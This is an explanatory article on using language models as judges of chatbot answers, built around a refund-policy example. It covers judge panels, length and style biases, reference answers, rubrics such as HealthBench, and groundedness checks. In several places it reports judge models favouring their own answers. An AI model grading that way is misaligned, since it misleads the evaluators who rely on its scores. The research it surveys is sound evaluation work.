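Averaging scores from several judges reduces the effect of their individual biases and random errors, if these differ between judges, but it doesn't reduce the bias they share. Averaging repeated scores from one model reduces only the random error.

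Averaging the scores of several judges can cancel out their length biases. In one of Apartsin and Aperstein's panels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was −0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and +0.23 for SmolLM2, a small open model. For the panel's average score, it was +0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers point out that the stronger judges were the ones that penalised length, so mixing strong and weak models may matter more than mixing models from different companies.

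A preference for markdown is a worse candidate for averaging out across judges, because all five of Soumik's judges have it to some degree. Their average style bias is +0.53, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.76 but far higher than GPT-4o's +0.10. A team that already used GPT-4o as its judge would increase its style bias by adding the other four.

A majority vote can even strengthen a bias that the judges share. If we ignore ties, the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 imply that they choose markdown 88%, 86% and 84% of the time. If their choices on each pair were independent, at least two of the three would choose markdown 95% of the time.

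When judges pass almost everything, a majority vote can catch fewer bad answers than a single judge. Take three judges that each fail 25% of bad answers and 4% of good ones, like the lenient judges of Jain and colleagues. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would fail only 16% of the bad answers. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a National University of Singapore project page about the same research, instead proposes a minority veto, in which a few rejections are enough to fail an answer. If one rejection were enough, the three judges would catch 58% of the bad answers and wrongly fail 12% of the good ones. The gain shrinks as the judges' errors become more alike, and a bad answer still passes if its good prose misleads all three.

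### Giving some judges more weight

More elaborate methods of combining judges estimate which judges to trust. Apartsin and Aperstein weight each judge by how well it agrees with the rest of the panel. This works well against judges whose errors are random. When they added six judges that scored at random to a panel of four, the plain average's correlation with quality fell to 0.16, while the weighted average's stayed at 0.25. But when a panel had four good judges and five that shared the same systematic error, the five became the consensus and the ranking was reversed.

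Weighting judges by how much they agree with each other could worsen fluency bias. On Soumik's style pairs, GPT-4o disagrees most with the other judges and is also the least biased, so weighting by agreement on such pairs would reduce its influence.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite, which is to discount judges whose outputs are highly correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian) likewise models the dependence between judges instead of treating each vote as separate evidence. Scores alone don't show why judges agree. Discounting correlated judges makes sense if they agree because they share a bias, but it takes weight away from the best judges if they agree because they are all right.

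*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores reflect both true quality and hidden factors that affect several judges at once, and tries to estimate these separately. Some of the hidden factors it found were associated with length, style and readability, and its combined scores were more accurate than those from averaging or majority voting. The judges were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for a panel of leading models.

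Kohli's results suggest that better methods of combining judges' verdicts bring only modest gains. Estimating each judge's error rates, or weighting judges by their known accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli didn't test *CARE*, and none of these tests varied the style of the answers.

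Google's guidance also recommends having at least two different models judge the same output. According to Lagonsin, Google expects their consensus to help teams notice, without immediate human review, when evaluation quality is slipping. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because two judges that both favor fluent answers will continue to agree as a chatbot becomes more polished and less accurate.

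The guidance also advises grading the same output several times, because large swings in the scores suggest an ambiguous rubric. It further recommends comparing judges with human experts using chance-corrected measures such as kappa. Neither check reveals a preference for polish that is consistent and shared by the experts. Using judges from several companies doesn't correct the preference either if they all favour polished answers. A team following the guidance could catch much of what these checks miss by also giving every judge on the panel the test with polished and plain versions.

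## Grading against reference answers and question-specific rubrics

Adding more judges doesn't help if none of them has access to the shop's refund policy. A reference answer supplies the missing fact. The team writes or checks it in advance and puts it in the judge's prompt as the standard for correctness. For the customer with the headphones, it might read: "No. Refunds close 14 days after delivery, so the deadline was 17 March."

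### From knowing the answer to comparing two texts

With a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to recall the right answer or work it out. It only has to find the claims in the chatbot's answer that the reference also covers and check whether they match. The deadline is 2 April in the chatbot's answer and 17 March in the reference, so even a model with no prior information about the shop can find the error.

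Grading against a reference answer should also weaken fluency bias. A judge that can't determine whether a claim is true relies mostly on how plausible the answer sounds, and good prose makes an answer sound more plausible. But if the answer gives a different date from the reference, the contradiction is just as easy to spot however well the chatbot writes.

A reference answer protects only against errors on the points it covers. If the chatbot also promised free return postage and the reference doesn't mention postage, the judge has to guess again. Jeong and colleagues found that a judge can also notice a contradiction and give it too little weight.

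*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) tested whether a reference solution helps a model grade mathematics. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten questions in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it reasoned first, and in 3 when it had a reference solution. Ten questions are very few, and models have become much better at mathematics since then. But GPT-4 made some of these mistakes on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. A reference can therefore help even a judge that is able to solve the problem itself.

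### Right references, wrong references and the judge's own

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) reports a much larger test. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, on subjects such as how to account for a short lease. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and experts gave three verdicts on each of the 1,200 responses. The experts marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of cases on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

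Five of the six models then acted as judges, with different references in the prompt. The wrong references were human answers that people had edited to contain an error, while keeping the style. The next table gives the judges' agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) on questions that GPT-4o can answer correctly:

| Reference in the prompt | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a professional | 0.69 |
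| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so it may matter little whether a person or a model wrote the reference, as long as it is correct. An unrelated reference made no clear difference. Judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none, mainly because they rejected correct answers. The wrong references kept the style of the right ones, so the judges must have been responding to content.

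A team might hope to avoid the work by letting the judge write its own reference. Krumdick and colleagues tested this too, and split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly as a candidate. These are the kappas for two of the judges when they chose between a correct and an incorrect response:

| Judge and questions | No reference | Its own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
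| GPT-4o, questions it got right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it got right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

A judge that writes its own reference answer gains no new facts. The reference helps a little on questions the judge already gets right, but on the rest, responses are graded against the judge's own mistake. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, so nearly a third of its references would be wrong, and a team can't tell which ones unless someone knows the answers.

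The table also suggests that a reference can help more than a bigger judge. With human references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B matched GPT-4o without references on questions each judge could answer itself, and did far better on questions each could not (0.63 against 0.30). Human references also reduced self-preference. Judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, especially when they had no reference or used one they had written themselves.

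Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about fluency from these results. The experts could see the human references while grading, so judges given those references agreed with the experts partly because both relied on the same text. The researchers also didn't vary how well the responses read. Judges with a correct reference passed fewer wrong answers, but we can't tell how many of the answers they newly rejected had originally passed because they were well written.

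### Tests on 2026 judges

All of Krumdick and colleagues' judges date from 2024. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, ran a similar comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models. Their 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells. A typical one asks for the median efficiency of a group of cells, which a program can compute from a database of 45,441 experimental records. Six question-answering systems wrote 4,530 answers, and only 20% were correct.

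| Judge | Kappa with reference | Kappa without | Wrong answers accepted with reference | Wrong answers accepted without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.09 | 10.3% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 17.0% | 58.0% |

Both small judges did better with a reference than Opus 5.5 did without one, which replicates the earlier finding with current models. Without a reference, Opus 5.5 also rejected 30.7% of the correct answers. Giving it passages from the literature instead of a reference barely helped (0.58).

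The labels here come from a calculation, so the judges can't have gained agreement by sharing people's taste in prose. The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, though, because the judge received the same number that was used to produce the labels, and the same rule for how close an answer had to be. It shows that Opus 5.5 can reliably match a paragraph to a figure. The questions are also an extreme case, since no model could know such medians from memory. A judge would need a reference less for general knowledge questions.

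Without reference answers, the judges' error rates varied enough between systems to distort comparisons. Both small judges gave the top rank to the system that answered from memory, which was right only 4.2% of the time. Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that could query the database, compared with 6% to 11% for systems that searched articles. It therefore overestimated the database system's accuracy, at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the wording of the answers caused this.

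### Errors in the references

Grading against a reference makes the reference's writer, rather than the judge, responsible for knowing the right answer. GPT-4 wrote the references supplied with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 either were incorrect or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning.

References that a program computes can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined tests in which a model has to apply written rules. In one set of tax problems, the program that computed the references omitted an instruction that a certain amount can't fall below zero. Adding it changed 27 of the 300 references. A shop that generates refund deadlines with a script could make a similar mistake, such as counting from the order date instead of the delivery date.

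Such errors persist because few teams look at references again after writing them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) adds that new test sets often copy their labels from older ones, including the mistakes. Using a panel of judges doesn't help, since every judge reads the same reference, and it may even hide the problem. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that references raised agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. If a wrong reference also raises agreement, the judges will disagree less often in the cases where disagreement would have been a useful warning.

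An easy way to find bad references is to look where good models contradict them. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit of 15 test sets. The team collected every question that at least one of the strongest models got wrong, then had judges look for a fault in the question, the answer options or the reference. The team removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%, and for about half of these at least two judges found a fault in the reference. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in one test set to 18.2% in another. The shop could do the same, with a support specialist making the final decision. This search will miss a reference that is wrong in the same way as the models, such as one that wrongly gives the common refund period of 30 days.

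### Outdated references and judges that overrule them

If the shop extends its refund period to 30 days but leaves the old references in place, a judge that follows them will fail correct answers, and the better it is at following references, the more consistently it will fail them. The shop can reduce the risk by storing the relevant policy clause with each reference and, when a clause changes, reviewing every reference that depends on it.

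Judges don't always follow the reference, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference. In one example, the correct answer to a question about a goalkeeper was Gianluigi Buffon, but the new reference named someone who had never played football. A judge that followed instructions would pass an answer that gave the new name and fail "Buffon".

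GPT-4o often failed to grade by the swapped reference answers. On science questions, its accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% after the swap. GPT-5 lost fewer than three percentage points on each of the four question sets. A version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, while the version without reasoning lost 49.3. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

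A judge is sometimes right to overrule a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges detect a wrong reference and correctly pass the answer that contradicted it. But a team can't control when this happens. Overruling is most likely for famous, stable facts, and Lee and colleagues found a smaller effect for facts that change quickly. A judge presumably has little information about one shop's refund period, so it will probably follow that reference even if it is out of date.

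### Correct answers that don't match

A correct answer can look different from the reference. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found about 30 invalid. Automatic grading was at fault in more than nine out of ten of those, while only about one in thirty had a wrong reference. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that graders failed correct answers mainly when a fixed rule compared the texts, because the rule couldn't recognise an equivalent formula.

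An LLM judge handles this better than a fixed rule, since it can recognise that "two weeks after it arrived" and "17 March" give the same deadline. But it may still be too literal. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the commands that voice assistants sent to other software. Both gave lower scores when they saw the reference command. *From Text to Voice* suggests that they may have penalised minor deviations from it, but the reference could equally have exposed real errors. To find out, a team can have a person check a few dozen of the answers that pass without a reference and fail with one.

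### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

Comparing an answer with a reference is easiest when the reference determines whether the answer is correct, and harder when the judge must decide how much credit to give a partly correct answer. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems. They gave four recent judges the problem, the student's answer, a reference solution and a marking scheme that assigned points to each step.

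| Grader | Same score as the expert | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |
| Second human grader, on 50 of the answers | 82.0% | 0% |

These models can solve such problems, and they were given the solution, but they lacked the human graders' sense of how serious each mistake was. Mao and colleagues examined 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's worst grading errors. In 26 cases it misjudged the severity of a mistake, often by giving partial credit for logic that wasn't there. In 20 it was too lenient about gaps in the argument, and in the other 18 it misinterpreted skipped steps or unusual notation. Asking the judge to verify each step first made its grading slightly worse. Even with two worked examples of grading for the same problem, the best two judges stayed below 40% exact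 agreement.

Students write less smoothly than language models do, but style explains little of the judge's error here. The researchers took 72 answers that the judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format with the same logic. The judge was still off by at least two points on 88.9% of them, and it would probably have graded some of the remaining 11.1% more accurately on a second attempt even without the rewriting.

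All four judges did better on solutions by language models than on those by students. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 67.6% of the language models' solutions and 37.7% of the students'. A shop grading its chatbot is closer to the first case, but 67.6% is still well below the agreement between two people. If the shop wants to grade the reasoning in a complicated customs calculation, giving the judge the final figure may not be enough.

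### Tasks with no single right answer

Many requests have several good answers, so a reference answer can only be an example. Shi and colleagues tested whether such examples still help judges. GPT-4o wrote references for five sets of open-ended tasks, and 11 weaker judges used them to choose the better answer in pairs that people had already compared.

| Prompt | Average over five sets | LLMBar pairs where the worse answer looks better | MT-Bench |
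|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no reference | 72.3% | 61.7% | 74.6% |
| The researchers' own prompt, no reference | 73.7% | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| Reference with little guidance on its use | 74.0% | 66.3% | 74.5% |
| Reference with detailed guidance | 79.1% | 74.9% | 76.7% |

Of the results in these studies, the LLMBar column comes closest to testing fluency bias directly. The prompt with references raised accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points over the standard prompt, compared with 2 points on MT-Bench. About half of the 13-point gain came from better instructions, since the researchers' prompt reached 67.8% without a reference. Adding a reference with little guidance raised accuracy by less than two points on average, so the prompt needs to explain how to use it.

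Stronger judges gained less. With human-corrected references, GPT-4o's accuracy on the LLMBar pairs rose from 85.4% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 85.3% to 88.6%.

The detailed prompt tells the judge to decide which answer more closely matches the reference, and discourages content that goes beyond it. This counters padding, but it could also penalise a good answer that takes a different approach, or favour answers that sound like the model that wrote the reference. Using several references might reduce these problems, but average accuracy on four of the sets rose only from 78.2% to 78.9% when each judge made separate comparisons with references from different models and took a majority vote. Putting three references into one prompt did worse than using one.

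### Rubrics written for one question

A question-specific rubric avoids the problem of style by listing what a good answer to that question must contain, in any wording. For the headphones, the shop's specialist might write four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Long answer with the wrong deadline | Short answer with the right deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer that 20 March is too late | +5 | 0 | +5 |
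| Gives 17 March as the deadline | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Explains what to do if the headphones are faulty | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a refund period other than 14 days | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | | −8 | 8 |

The long answer gets no points for polish because none of the criteria cover it. If the shop cares about tone, it can add a criterion for tone and decide how much weight to give it.

The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, works through a case in which a woman with diabetes is nervous about starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing the fear of needles and 4 for advising the patient to consult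 a doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is

score = points earned / total positive points available

An answer that meets all four positive criteria scores 22/22, or 100%. If it also includes an invented clinical detail, it scores 14/22, or 64%. The judge grades each criterion in a separate call, so one conversation can take 10 to 20 calls. Only 8% of the criteria concern communication quality, while 33% concern accuracy and 39% completeness.

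A criterion supplies knowledge the judge lacks only if it contains the fact, as "Gives 17 March as the deadline" does. With a criterion like "Invents clinical information", the judge has to recognise the invention without help, so a fluent falsehood can still go undetected. A team should therefore write the correct fact into a criterion wherever it can.

Rubrics can also bring back a preference for length, because an answer that covers more topics has more chances to earn points. According to Inspect Evals, physicians writing without AI scored 13% on HealthBench, while GPT-4o scored 32%. The scores alone don't show whether the physicians gave worse advice or mentioned fewer of the items in the rubric. Deducting points for irrelevant or excessive detail would counter the preference for length.

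### How well the HealthBench grader agrees with physicians

Medical answers are hard for model judges to grade. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), frontier models and specialists made the same head-to-head comparisons of medical answers. The models usually picked the same overall winner as the specialists, but the average correlation between their rankings of the AI tools and the specialists' rankings was only 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers.

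The grader in HealthBench has a narrower task, judging whether an answer meets one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. Agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among physicians. These percentages are probably F1 scores too. They can't be simple shares of matching verdicts, because physicians who graded the same item were unanimous 77.5% of the time.

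The grader therefore predicts a physician's verdict about as well as another physician does. That is a reasonable target, but the grader could still share a fluency bias with physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas also analyzed about 61,000 physician verdicts to find out why physicians disagreed. The choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the disagreement, so rewording criteria may reduce it less than a team would hope. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This suggests that the shop should check that each test question states the delivery date before spending more time on the rubric.

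With narrow criteria, a cheap judge may be enough. The maintainers of Inspect Evals compared three small models' verdicts with physicians' and found no statistically significant difference between the models. The choice of judge may still affect the totals. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, OpenAI's o1 model had an error rate of 20% on a set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, compared with 8% in OpenAI's results. The 20% comes from only 250 conversations, however.

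### The cost of references and rubrics

Writing, cleaning and verifying each question and its reference answer in Krumdick and colleagues' finance set took about an hour, or roughly 160 hours in all. Most refund questions would take far less time. The team can also have a model draft the reference answers and pay experts only to check them, which worked nearly as well in that study. The model that drafts them should not be the judge, because Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge shows more self-preference when it uses its own references, even if people have verified them.

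The shop can reuse a reference or rubric for every later version of the chatbot until the policy changes. Some criteria also work for many questions, such as the penalty for giving a refund period other than 14 days. The shop could start with the questions customers ask most and those where a wrong answer would cost the most. It can't write references in advance for everything customers will ask, so most live questions won't have one.

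## Checking an answer's claims against source documents

A groundedness check compares the claims in an answer with source documents, such as the shop's returns policy. That policy already covers many of the live questions that have no reference answer. Like a reference answer, the documents give the judge facts it lacked, but nobody has to anticipate each question.

A chatbot's answers need this check even when it has the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard of how often models hallucinate, or add unsupported content, when summarizing supplied documents. The rates were between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from four leading AI companies.

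A judge needs access to the source documents to check an answer's claims against them. Raja (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, describes using one judge that saw only a finished article and another that also saw the files behind it. The second judge raised eight objections and failed an article that the first had passed. Raja had no human labels to show which judge was more accurate.

### How the check works

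The check has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, leaving out greetings and other text that asserts nothing.
2. Find the passages in the source that bear on each claim.
3. Decide whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't cover it.
4. Combine these verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims helps because some may be supported and others not. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a summary says that airlines blame weather and labor problems, which they call beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disagrees only about labor and accepts that airlines can't control the weather, so one of the sentence's four claims is unsupported.

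Each claim also has to make sense on its own. "You have until then" is unclear without the sentence before it, so some systems rewrite claims to replace words like "then" with what they refer to. The judge needs the customer's message too, because the policy gives the refund period but not the date the headphones arrived.

A short policy can go into the prompt in full. A large help centre has to be searched, and the evidence for one claim may be in two places, such as a general rule and an exception for holiday purchases. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) gave a checker long documents either whole or in pieces of about 500 tokens. The checker was noticeably more likely to call a claim unsupported when no single piece contained all the wording that the claim shared with the document.

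The third step needs a clear rule for claims that the source documents don't mention. *LLMpedia* (2026) warns that a judge without such a rule treats "the evidence does not mention this" as "the evidence refutes this". The paper's prompt allows a verdict of "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. The distinction is useful to the shop because a contradicted claim is an error in the answer, while a claim the policy doesn't cover may be correct and reveal a gap in the policy.

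### One wrong claim out of five

The chatbot's long answer about the headphones contains a deadline and four steps for returning them. Suppose that the policy confirms all four steps:

| Claim in the answer | What the policy says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can get a refund until 2 April, 30 days after delivery | Refunds close 14 days after delivery | Contradicted |
| The customer must request the return in their account | The same | Supported |
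| The customer must print the return label | The same | Supported |
| The headphones must go back in their original box | The same | Supported |
| The customer can leave the parcel at any drop-off point | The same | Supported |

The source supports four of the five claims, or 80%. The answer must still fail because the one error is about the only thing the customer asked.

The support share also depends on how finely the judge splits the text. If it counts the 30-day period and the date of 2 April as separate claims, the share falls to four out of six, or 67%. Under the original split, the share rises to 90% if the chatbot adds five more correct details about packaging. Averaging can therefore reward padding, even though the answer still gives the customer the wrong deadline.

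The strict alternative is to fail an answer if any claim lacks support. The prompt in *CLATTER* (2025) applies this rule to the parts of a single claim. The claim fails if the document contradicts or omits even one part.

Under the strict rule, a single false alarm fails the whole answer. Two commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson tested passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a judge with these rates makes independent errors, it will pass a fully supported five-claim answer only 56% of the time (0.89^5). It will fail a five-claim answer with one unsupported claim about 79% of the time, sometimes because it flagged a supported claim instead of the unsupported one.

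A compromise is to fail an answer only for a material error. The shop could list the kinds of claim that matter most, such as deadlines, prices and who qualifies for a refund, and fail any answer that gets one of these wrong. An incorrect closing time for a drop-off point might lower the score without failing the answer. Engineers can still use the support share to see whether the chatbot is generally improving, as long as they don't change the splitting method.

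### People average too

The strict rule can lower a judge's agreement with people, even when the rule is right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four sets of summaries in which each summary had a single human label for whether the whole summary was faithful to its source. Five open-weight models judged the summaries one sentence at a time. The researchers then compared the human labels with the average of the sentence verdicts and with the strict rule's verdicts.

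For all five judges, the human labels on two of the sets correlated better with the average. On the other two sets, this was true for three of the five judges. A judge's false alarms affect a strict rule more, which could produce the same pattern, but the researchers estimated the judges' error rates and concluded that they were too low to explain it.

A reviewer also checked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Some of these, especially in one set, were leftover website text rather than ordinary factual mistakes. People had apparently accepted many of the summaries because most of the content was right.

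A team that chooses its checker by how well it matches such labels may therefore choose one that accepts the wrong refund deadline. The team can avoid this by asking people to label each claim and then applying the strict rule to their labels.

### Grounded, true and relevant

A claim is grounded if the source supports it, and true if it matches the facts, which may differ from the source. If the shop has shortened its refund period to 14 days but the policy page still lists 30, the answer "You have until 2 April", based on the 30-day period, is grounded but false. If the chatbot correctly mentions a manufacturer's warranty that the policy doesn't cover, the claim is true but not grounded.

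Relevance is a third property, which the four return steps lack here even if they are grounded and true.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) measured groundedness and correctness separately for a policy assistant for students. On a scale from 0 to 2, people gave its answers an average of 1.63 for groundedness but only 1.24 for correctness. A GPT-5.4 judge, which received the passages the assistant had used, agreed moderately with people on groundedness (a weighted kappa of 0.40) but barely on correctness (0.14). It also rated correctness higher than people did, with an average of 1.44. The judge could use the passages to check whether the assistant had followed them, but not to find what the search had missed.

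### How accurate checkers are on single claims

An early method, FActScore (2023), splits a biography into small facts, checks each against outside sources and reports the share that the sources support. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 such facts, so checking them all against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. SAFE (2024) uses web searches to check the facts in long answers.

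*MiniCheck* reduced the cost of checking by training a small model solely to decide whether a document supports a claim. GPT-4 wrote training documents in which a fact followed only from two sentences together, then versions missing one of those sentences, so that the fact no longer followed. The researchers tested the model on about 13,000 human-labelled claims from ten datasets. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 50%) was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. The test cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

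By November 2026, the best systems had reached about 79.5% on an expanded version with 11 datasets and 29,320 claims. One was Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models. On a sample of the claims, it scored 80.0%, not significantly higher than the 79.6% its strictest model scored alone.

Bad labels may partly explain the slow progress. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that about 16% of the examples they examined from 14 fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous or mislabelled, enough to change the ranking of models. The labels in ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, look especially doubtful. GPT-4 scored 59% on it in 2024, and the leading systems in 2026 still score only 59% to 61%, though they score about 90% on another dataset.

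### How accurate judges are on whole answers

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's test of whether long answers stay within a supplied document. An answer fails if it contains a single ungrounded claim. To choose a prompt for each judge model, the researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on about 400 answers, of which only about 60 were ungrounded. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) later replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, after testing the new judges on 320 human-rated answers.

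In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had 18 trained annotators label individual sentences in answers based on supplied texts. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so several people labelled each sentence. The strictest sentence label then became the label for the whole answer.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) instead tested judges on single claims. One person labelled 101 claims, 46 of them as unsupported.

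The table gives each judge's sensitivity and specificity, with some figures calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test | Judge | Grounded items passed | Ungrounded items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and colleagues, whole answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 55% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 44% |
| | GPT-4o | 83% | 68% |
| Cheng and colleagues, whole answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 49% |
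| | GPT-5 | 73% | 68% |
| Chen and colleagues, whole answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 71% | 82% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, single claims | Gemini 3 Flash | 91–95% | 100% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 91–95% | 98% |

The judges for FACTS Grounding missed between a third and a little over half of the ungrounded answers. GPT-5 caught 46 of 68 with the prompt that Cheng and colleagues chose, but only 19 with an older prompt. Its overall accuracy was still higher with the older prompt, at 79% against 72%, because it wrongly failed fewer grounded answers. Passing every answer would also have been right 79% of the time. As with the feedback on students' programs, anyone choosing by raw agreement would have picked the judge that caught fewer errors.

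The near-perfect results in the last two rows are encouraging, but they come from an easier test. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had already called supported and unsupported. In ordinary traffic, supported verdicts may be far more common, so even a small error rate among them could mean many missed errors. A second annotator was also more lenient than GPT-5.2, which flagged 12 claims that the annotator considered supported.

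Chen and colleagues found that detectors did much better on answers that a model had deliberately written to be wrong than on mistakes that arose naturally, so a team that tests its judge only with planted errors will probably overestimate how well it catches natural ones. The judge also did worse on long sources. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bad answers it caught with the share of answers it flagged that were actually bad, fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000.

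### Different judges, different scores

Two judges can be about equally accurate and still flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo, which had a balanced accuracy of 76.2%, with a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which had 77.4%. On five of 14 datasets, the two judges agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse.

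These differences can greatly change a chatbot's score. In Jacovi and colleagues' public set, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 70.8% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to be grounded, but GPT-4o judged only 50.2% of them to be. On average, judges also scored their own models' answers about three percentage points higher than other models' answers.

Scores from more recent judges still differ. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 answers for groundedness with the same instructions, and their scores had a correlation of 0.44 and a kappa of 0.35. The shop should therefore compare groundedness scores only when they come from the same judge and prompt, and shouldn't take a score of 90% to mean that 90% of the answers are grounded.

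Some of the disagreement comes from partial support, which people also judge differently from one another. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), GPT-4o gave exactly the same label as people 56% of the time when people labelled from scratch. Most disagreements concerned passages that partly supported a sentence. Another person reviewed the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original human label, so the 56% probably understates GPT-4o's accuracy.

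### Does splitting remove fluency bias?

Splitting an answer into claims should weaken fluency bias, as a reference answer does, because the judge compares each claim with a source text. Splitting also removes friendly openings and neat lists, and it makes the judge justify each verdict instead of forming a general impression.

Jacovi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on the whole response, it passed 94% of the ungrounded answers. When it labelled each sentence and quoted supporting text, it passed only 32%. But it wrongly failed 17% of the grounded answers, up from 1%, so the second prompt may mainly have made it stricter. The researchers didn't vary the answers' polish, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from reduced fluency bias.

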